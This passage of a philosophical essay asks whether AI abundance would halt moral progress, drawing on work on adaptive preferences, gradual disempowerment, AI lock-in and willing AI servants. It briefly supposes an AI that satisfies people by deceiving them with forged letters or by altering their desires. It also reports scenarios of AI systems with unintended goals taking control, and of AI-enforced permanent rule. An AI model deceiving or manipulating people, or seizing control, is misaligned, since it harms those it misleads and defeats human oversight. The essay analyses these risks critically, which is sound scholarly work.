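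The lock-in paper followed a year later, with the same lead author. It aimed to show that the loop between people and AI exists, and left ways of preventing lock-in to future work. It also called for randomised experiments with human users, and suggested that AI companies are best placed to run them because they can change how their own chatbots behave and observe the effects over months.

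## Whether satisfying everyone's present wants would end moral change

Suppose that AI gives everyone food, housing, medical care and protection from violence, but ordinary people have no power over how it does so. Nobody needs to work, and hardly anyone can change the laws. This is roughly the country ruled by Mill's good despot, except that this ruler could actually keep track of every district.

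The argument that moral progress would stop if everyone's present wants were satisfied has three premises: past progress required contestation, contestation required discontent, and satisfying present wants removes discontent. Nobody has lived in a fully satisfied world, so the third premise has to be tested on an imaginary case. Anderson distrusts moral judgements about imaginary cases, but this test only requires judging whether several people's wishes can come true together.

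### Three people with conflicting wishes

A planter owns a woman under the law of his island, and she wants to leave. An abolitionist in a distant city, who has never met either of them, wants her to be free. Then AI provides for all three. Machines cut the cane, so the planter no longer needs her work, and she has a comfortable house, good food and a doctor. But he still owns her, and can forbid her to leave the estate or to marry.

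Material plenty hasn't given the woman what she most wants. If she is anything like Douglass, she will think about leaving more often now that she has time to think. Plenty also leaves the abolitionist's objection in place, since he was already well fed. So if satisfying present wants means meeting material needs, it does not remove discontent. Plenty might still help the woman indirectly, because planters bought slaves mainly for their labour and would have less reason to keep them if they could get sugar another way. But some planters also enjoyed rank and being obeyed, which machines that harvest cane would not give them.

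Suppose that AI tries to grant all their wishes, including their wishes about one another. The planter wants to keep the woman, and she wants to go. However rich the island becomes, AI can't satisfy them both without changing somebody, separating them or deceiving them.

If AI made the planter want the woman to be free, all three people would be satisfied. If it made her want to stay, it would probably have to change the abolitionist too. Freeing her takes fewer changes here only because two of the three people disagree with the planter. In a town with one slave and fifty people who approve of slavery, making the slave content would take fewer changes. The instruction to satisfy everyone gives no reason to prefer either result.

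How AI changes people also matters. If it gives the planter reasons, he can answer them, and his neighbours can hear the argument and join in. But if it directly alters his desires or the woman's, the disagreement ends without anyone learning anything, and nobody is left who wants to reopen it.

Separation can satisfy only some wishes. AI could give the planter an estate staffed by machines and the woman a house on another island, which would satisfy him if he wanted any servant, but not if he wanted her in particular. If she stayed enslaved, moving the abolitionist further away would not satisfy him, because his wish is about her, not his own surroundings. Separation can help dissent by giving people who reject a rule somewhere to live without it, but it can also remove them from the dispute. In 1739 the British made peace with a group of Jamaican Maroons, escaped slaves and their descendants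 who had fought them for years. The treaty recognised the Maroons' freedom and gave them land. In return they agreed to hand over new runaways and help put down revolts, and Maroons later fought against Samuel Sharpe's rebels.

Deceiving the abolitionist might be easiest. AI could send him letters in the woman's name about her new life as a free dressmaker. He would feel content and turn to another cause, although his wish had not come true. His dissent would end because he would not know there was anything to investigate, but one honest visitor could revive it. AI could also deceive the planter by leaving a convincing machine in the woman's place. She would be free, but he would still believe he had a right to own people.

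Satisfying everyone in this fuller sense would remove discontent, but possibly by manipulating the people who were right. Some AI researchers therefore reject present preferences as a target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that preferences change, conflict and can be antisocial, and that people construct them from reasons and values. They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those norms. An assistant on the island would then not have to help the planter catch a runaway just because he wanted it to. But this would protect the woman only if she took part in the negotiation, and eighteenth-century planters would have excluded her.

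### Contentment as evidence of justice

Slavery may already have changed what the woman wants, so AI may not need to. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes the standard case of an adaptive preference as one in which people scale back their desires to match what is probable or at least possible. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous, because the fox changes his mind out of frustration rather than by thinking about the grapes. The Stoics, by contrast, recommended deliberately training oneself to want less.

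The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raise the separate objection that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region. Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation.

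Contentment is weak evidence of justice because a person may say she is content when her society treats her well, when she has given up hoping for anything better, or when she is afraid to complain. It is still some evidence, since most people who say they like their jobs probably do. The evidence is weakest where people have never had the alternative. Someone whom AI has always looked after may not miss having a say in the laws, just as most of the New Zealand women who enrolled to vote in 1893 had never petitioned for the vote.

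The main reply is that discounting what people say they want is paternalistic. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* makes this charge in its title. If a poor woman's acceptance of her life does not count, somebody else has to decide what she would want under better conditions. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that theories which count only suitably informed or independent desires may encourage policies that override people's actual desires. A powerful AI would increase this danger because it could act on its own theory of what everybody really wants.

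The reply gives a strong reason not to override people's wants, but only a weak reason not to give them more options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a policy is paternalistic when its only justification is that it benefits someone who would prefer not to be treated that way. Digging a well for the village does not meet this definition if the women are glad to have it or can ignore it. A law that lets the woman on the island leave does not meet it either, because she can still stay. If she leaves as soon as she can, her earlier contentment was poor evidence that she wanted to stay.

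Sen's remedy was democratic discussion, in which people can learn what others have and reconsider what they will put up with. It is hard to apply in a world where people have no power. They could still hold discussions, but Mill would expect few of them to prepare for a debate that could not affect anything.

### Objecting without leverage

People can also be discontented but unable to change anything. In Sharpe's strike, the slaves' refusal to work threatened the planters' income. If machines had cut the cane, the planters could have ignored the strike, however unhappy the strikers were.

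Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this concern to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, and because these institutions need people to function. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate.

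If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people will lose to firms that don't. Wages shrink, and people lose power as consumers. The government raises its money by taxing AI companies, so it has less reason to listen to voters. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. This can happen without any AI rebelling or people becoming poor. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on benefits or investments but lose their influence over where the economy is going.

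So moral progress could stop even if all three premises about discontent were false. The two dangers also call for different remedies. Showing people what they are missing might help if they have stopped minding an injustice, but it will only make them angrier if they already mind and have no leverage.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Correcting the mistake makes the comparison more useful, because these two governments use oil money to provide for their citizens while giving them little political power. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new benefits.

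Saudi Arabia has still changed some rules. Women drove through Riyadh in 1990 to protest the ban on women driving, and others did the same later. The government lifted the ban in June 2018, a few weeks after arresting several of the women who had campaigned against it. A ruler who does not need people's cooperation may still reform, but he can choose when and punish those who asked for it. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one. This suggests that people keep more power if they secure their rights before the government stops needing their cooperation.

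Leverage doesn't always help moral progress. The Anti-Saloon League had plenty of it, and so did the slaveholders of the American South. These planters owned slaves mainly because they depended on their labour. When an economy doesn't need people's labour, those in power have less reason to exploit them, but also less reason to listen to them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers who let all this happen. He points to the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812), the Swing riots, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

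It seems unlikely that everyone would stay passive. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and his examples involve people who were losing their livelihoods. If AI kept everyone comfortable, fewer people would have that reason to revolt. The writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who object.

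Recent campaigns against AI fit this pattern. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades, and protests by Google's employees halted its work on a Pentagon AI project. Ministers needed the votes of the students' parents, and Google needed its engineers. Other targets denied responsibility, played down the harm or delayed. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, did not pay fines imposed under European privacy law, and regulators had trouble enforcing them because it had no offices or assets in the European Union. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases, so their study does not show how often such campaigns succeed.

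### Lock-in by advanced AI

A ruler with advanced AI might be able to prevent change more completely than any past government. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes beliefs becoming fixed by accident as people and chatbots learn from each other. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether somebody could cause lock-in on purpose. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that its designers can make it pursue the goals they choose.

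They list four things that have destabilised governments. Other countries invade, or set an example that makes people lose faith in their own system. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors have different ideas. New technologies favour new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finally, people rebel, often with the help of soldiers and officials who refuse to defend the government.

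Advanced AI could weaken all four. A world government would have no foreign rivals. AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. Once a society had invented every important technology, no new ones would upset it. And a government whose soldiers were loyal machines would not have to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd, as Serbian security forces did in 2000.

The AI systems' values might drift as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a government could store the original values in many places, restart unaltered copies of its AI to judge difficult cases, and have systems check one another. In the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. They conclude that a dominant institution could probably keep its goals for millions of years. They argue that this is feasible, not that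 it is likely, and it depends on finding a way to make AI reliably pursue chosen goals. If nobody does, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to take control, which would be little better for moral progress.

The four sources of instability may not matter equally. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Democratic opinion can also change without new generations. About a third of the Swiss men who voted on women's suffrage in 1959 supported it, and about two-thirds did in 1971. Far too few voters can have died in those twelve years to explain most of the difference, so many men must have changed their minds or started voting. People who lived for centuries might still change their minds if they kept hearing objections and could act on them.

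The loss of soldiers who can refuse orders seems more serious, because nonviolent campaigns have often depended on them. It would affect a miserable population as much as a contented one, but comfort might make people less likely to resist while they still could. Finnveden and colleagues note that stability would be more attractive in a world where everyone could be extremely rich at the same time. Someone with a beautiful house and perfect health might not much mind that the constitution could never change again.

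### Leaving moral questions to AI

Moral change could also slow down without any government wanting to prevent it, if people let AI make moral decisions for them. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that companies will tend to build AI with conventional values, because people trust machines that judge as they do. People who rely on such machines will have less practice at judging for themselves and will hear less from reformers. Rules can also outlive the opinions behind them. English employment law, for example, still contains rules that courts developed for masters and servants.

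Kenward and Sinclair argue that giving machines more progressive values would not solve the problem. An engineer who chose those values would be imposing a personal view on everyone else, without the legitimacy that comes from at least trying to reflect what people think. Users might also reject the machines' advice, since people tend to dislike anyone who seems to claim moral superiority.

The point about legitimacy still seems right, but the prediction that people would reject the advice now looks doubtful. Biased AI writing assistants have shifted people's stated views on the death penalty and other issues, which suggests that machines can persuade people who do not feel judged. Kenward and Sinclair's test for whether conventional machines impede progress is also too easy to meet, because it requires only that people sometimes listen to the machines when they might have listened to a reformer.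 Whether the machines slow progress overall depends on whom people would otherwise have listened to. Some would have listened to a bigot, and a conventional machine may be an improvement on that.

A much more intelligent AI might do better than convention by working out what is right and persuading everyone. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives two reasons to doubt that people would end up agreeing. Much present agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful whatever people ultimately value. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

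Forethought makes the argument both to people who believe in objective moral truths and to those who don't. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people would not want to act on them, even after learning them. If no such truths exist, different people have no reason to reach the same view. Forethought also doubts that past progress will simply continue, since it often came from groups that spoke up for themselves, which chickens and future people cannot do.

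These are good reasons not to expect complete agreement, but Forethought sets a high standard. It asks whether people would agree closely enough, even about which experiences are most valuable, to create a future nearly as good as possible. Ending slavery did not require that much agreement. People with very different religions and philosophies could all oppose it, and future reforms may not need much more.

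Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people who disagree. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better. Parliament did something similar in 1833, when it gave slave owners £20 million. On the island, the abolitionist could buy the woman's freedom if the planter wanted the money more than he wanted to keep her. But she has nothing of her own to trade, so she depends on a stranger's generosity. The planter might also threaten to treat her worse unless the abolitionist paid more, and Forethought regards such threats as a serious danger.

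Abundance could make such generosity more common, because people who already have everything they want for themselves lose little by giving away the rest. Forethought points out that this hasn't happened much among the very rich. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. People can always find more to want, such as having more than their rivals.

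People who meant to decide moral questions themselves could still hand some of them to AI by accident, because carrying out a task can be hard to distinguish from governing. Kenward and Sinclair mention algorithms that help decide immigration cases in Canada. Processing applications is a task, but processing thousands of them applies a view about which migrants matter. A society could hand over many such tasks without voting to let AI govern. People would keep the right to overrule the machines, but moral change would be protected only if somebody was dissatisfied enough to use that right.

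### AI built to be content

AI systems might be among those a satisfied society wrongs. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines future AIs that matter morally and are about as intelligent as humans. Their designers have made them want nothing except to serve people. They enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral and are free to leave at any time, but never want to.

Bales argues that creating willing AI servants would still be wrong, other things being equal, because it would impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves. Such a servant wants to cook only because somebody else wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she has some wishes of her own and the AI has none. How the servant came to have its desires also matters. In another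 philosopher's example, a dean hypnotises a relaxed academic so that she becomes as industrious as her colleague. The two now have much the same desires, but the hypnotised academic has hers because the dean imposed them. The designers of a willing servant likewise choose its desires for their own benefit.

There is a good case on the other side. The AI has a happy life, and its designers probably would not have created it if they had not wanted a servant. Bales reports that the philosopher Steve Petersen puts little weight on people's instinctive dislike of AI servants, because such reactions have a poor record. Bales also assumes that autonomy depends on a person's relationships and history, which some philosophers deny. Anyone who thinks that only happiness or satisfied desires matter will have no objection.

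If Bales is right, though, nobody could detect the wrong the way Anderson detects the wrong of slavery. Slaves who ran away disproved their owners' claim that they were content, but the makers of a willing AI could make the same claim truthfully. The AI would never break a tool or leave without permission. Animals at least struggle and cry out, which led many of their defenders to sympathise with them. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about the temptation to create human-grade AI that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its makers.

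It might not matter whether such an AI has feelings. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) adopt the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing. They argue that an AI could have both without feeling anything, although they don't think present systems do. It could then have valid claims on others even if it couldn't suffer when they ignored those claims. On this view, a system that wanted only to serve might not count as a person if it had no view of its own about what is worth pursuing. Designers might then have an incentive not to give it one.

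Philosophers have raised these objections before any AI servant has complained, and perhaps before any exists that could. So people can dissent on behalf of AI servants that are content. But they would have to persuade those who benefit from the servants every day, using only arguments, and arguments alone persuaded few planters.

### Protecting disagreement

Even if a satisfied world made less moral progress, it might also need less. Much past reform dealt with hunger, violence and dangerous work, and a society without them would have fewer wrongs to correct. This argument is strong where scarcity caused the wrong, since factory owners would have no reason to employ children if machines did everything. It is weaker for wrongs that people commit even when they are comfortable. People in rich countries eat more meat than people in poor ones, and cheap AI could create new kinds of mind to mistreat.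 A society may also be doing something wrong that nobody has identified, so it cannot know how much progress it still needs.

Conflict also hurts people, often those it is supposed to help. Militias killed hundreds of black Jamaicans after Sharpe's strike, and the American Civil War killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Nobody should keep people poor or oppressed so that they will go on protesting. If reform can come from conversation, or from people who are upset about somebody else's treatment, an end to riots would be a gain. But it is hard to reduce conflict's harm without making it easier to ignore the people who object.

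Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt and propose designing AI for a world in which moral disagreement never ends. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people who disagree live side by side.

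They recommend that AI systems take account of their situation and keep learning as norms change, and that communities be able to adapt the systems they use to their own norms. Authority over the systems should be spread among users, developers, companies and regulators, so that nobody can impose a single set of values on everyone. This would make it harder to lock in a mistake. If one community's AI treated a reformer's idea as nonsense, another's might take it seriously.

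But managing conflict peacefully can also protect an injustice. In 1820 Congress settled a dispute over slavery by admitting Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside anti-slavery petitions without discussing them. Such measures helped to hold the country together until 1861, while the number of slaves grew from about 1.5 million to nearly 4 million. If a slaveholding community had been able to adapt its own AI, it would presumably have taught it to catch runaways.

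Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that some ways of handling conflict work better than others and that communities would have to respect the wider society's limits. But they justify those limits mainly as protection against instability, and slavery was stable for a long time. Their proposal would do more for moral progress if it also guaranteed that people could leave a community and that those it mistreated could appeal to someone outside it, both of which the woman on the island needs.

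AI could also protect dissent more directly. It could connect people who had the same complaint, if they agreed, and translate their case for those who had never heard it. Designers could build AI police that refused to attack peaceful protesters, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers used to provide. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting and moral reflection. Such a constitution would use the tools of lock-in to keep change possible. However, the people in charge of the AI would often be the ones the dissenters were complaining about, so the protections would have to be in place before those people wanted to remove them.

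Abundance would also make experiments in living less risky. When a utopian community failed in the 1840s, its members could lose their savings and their homes. With guaranteed food and housing, people could try a new kind of family, school or farm and go back to their old lives if they disliked it. Others could see the results, but if they had no power over their own laws, they could copy only the parts that needed no one's permission.
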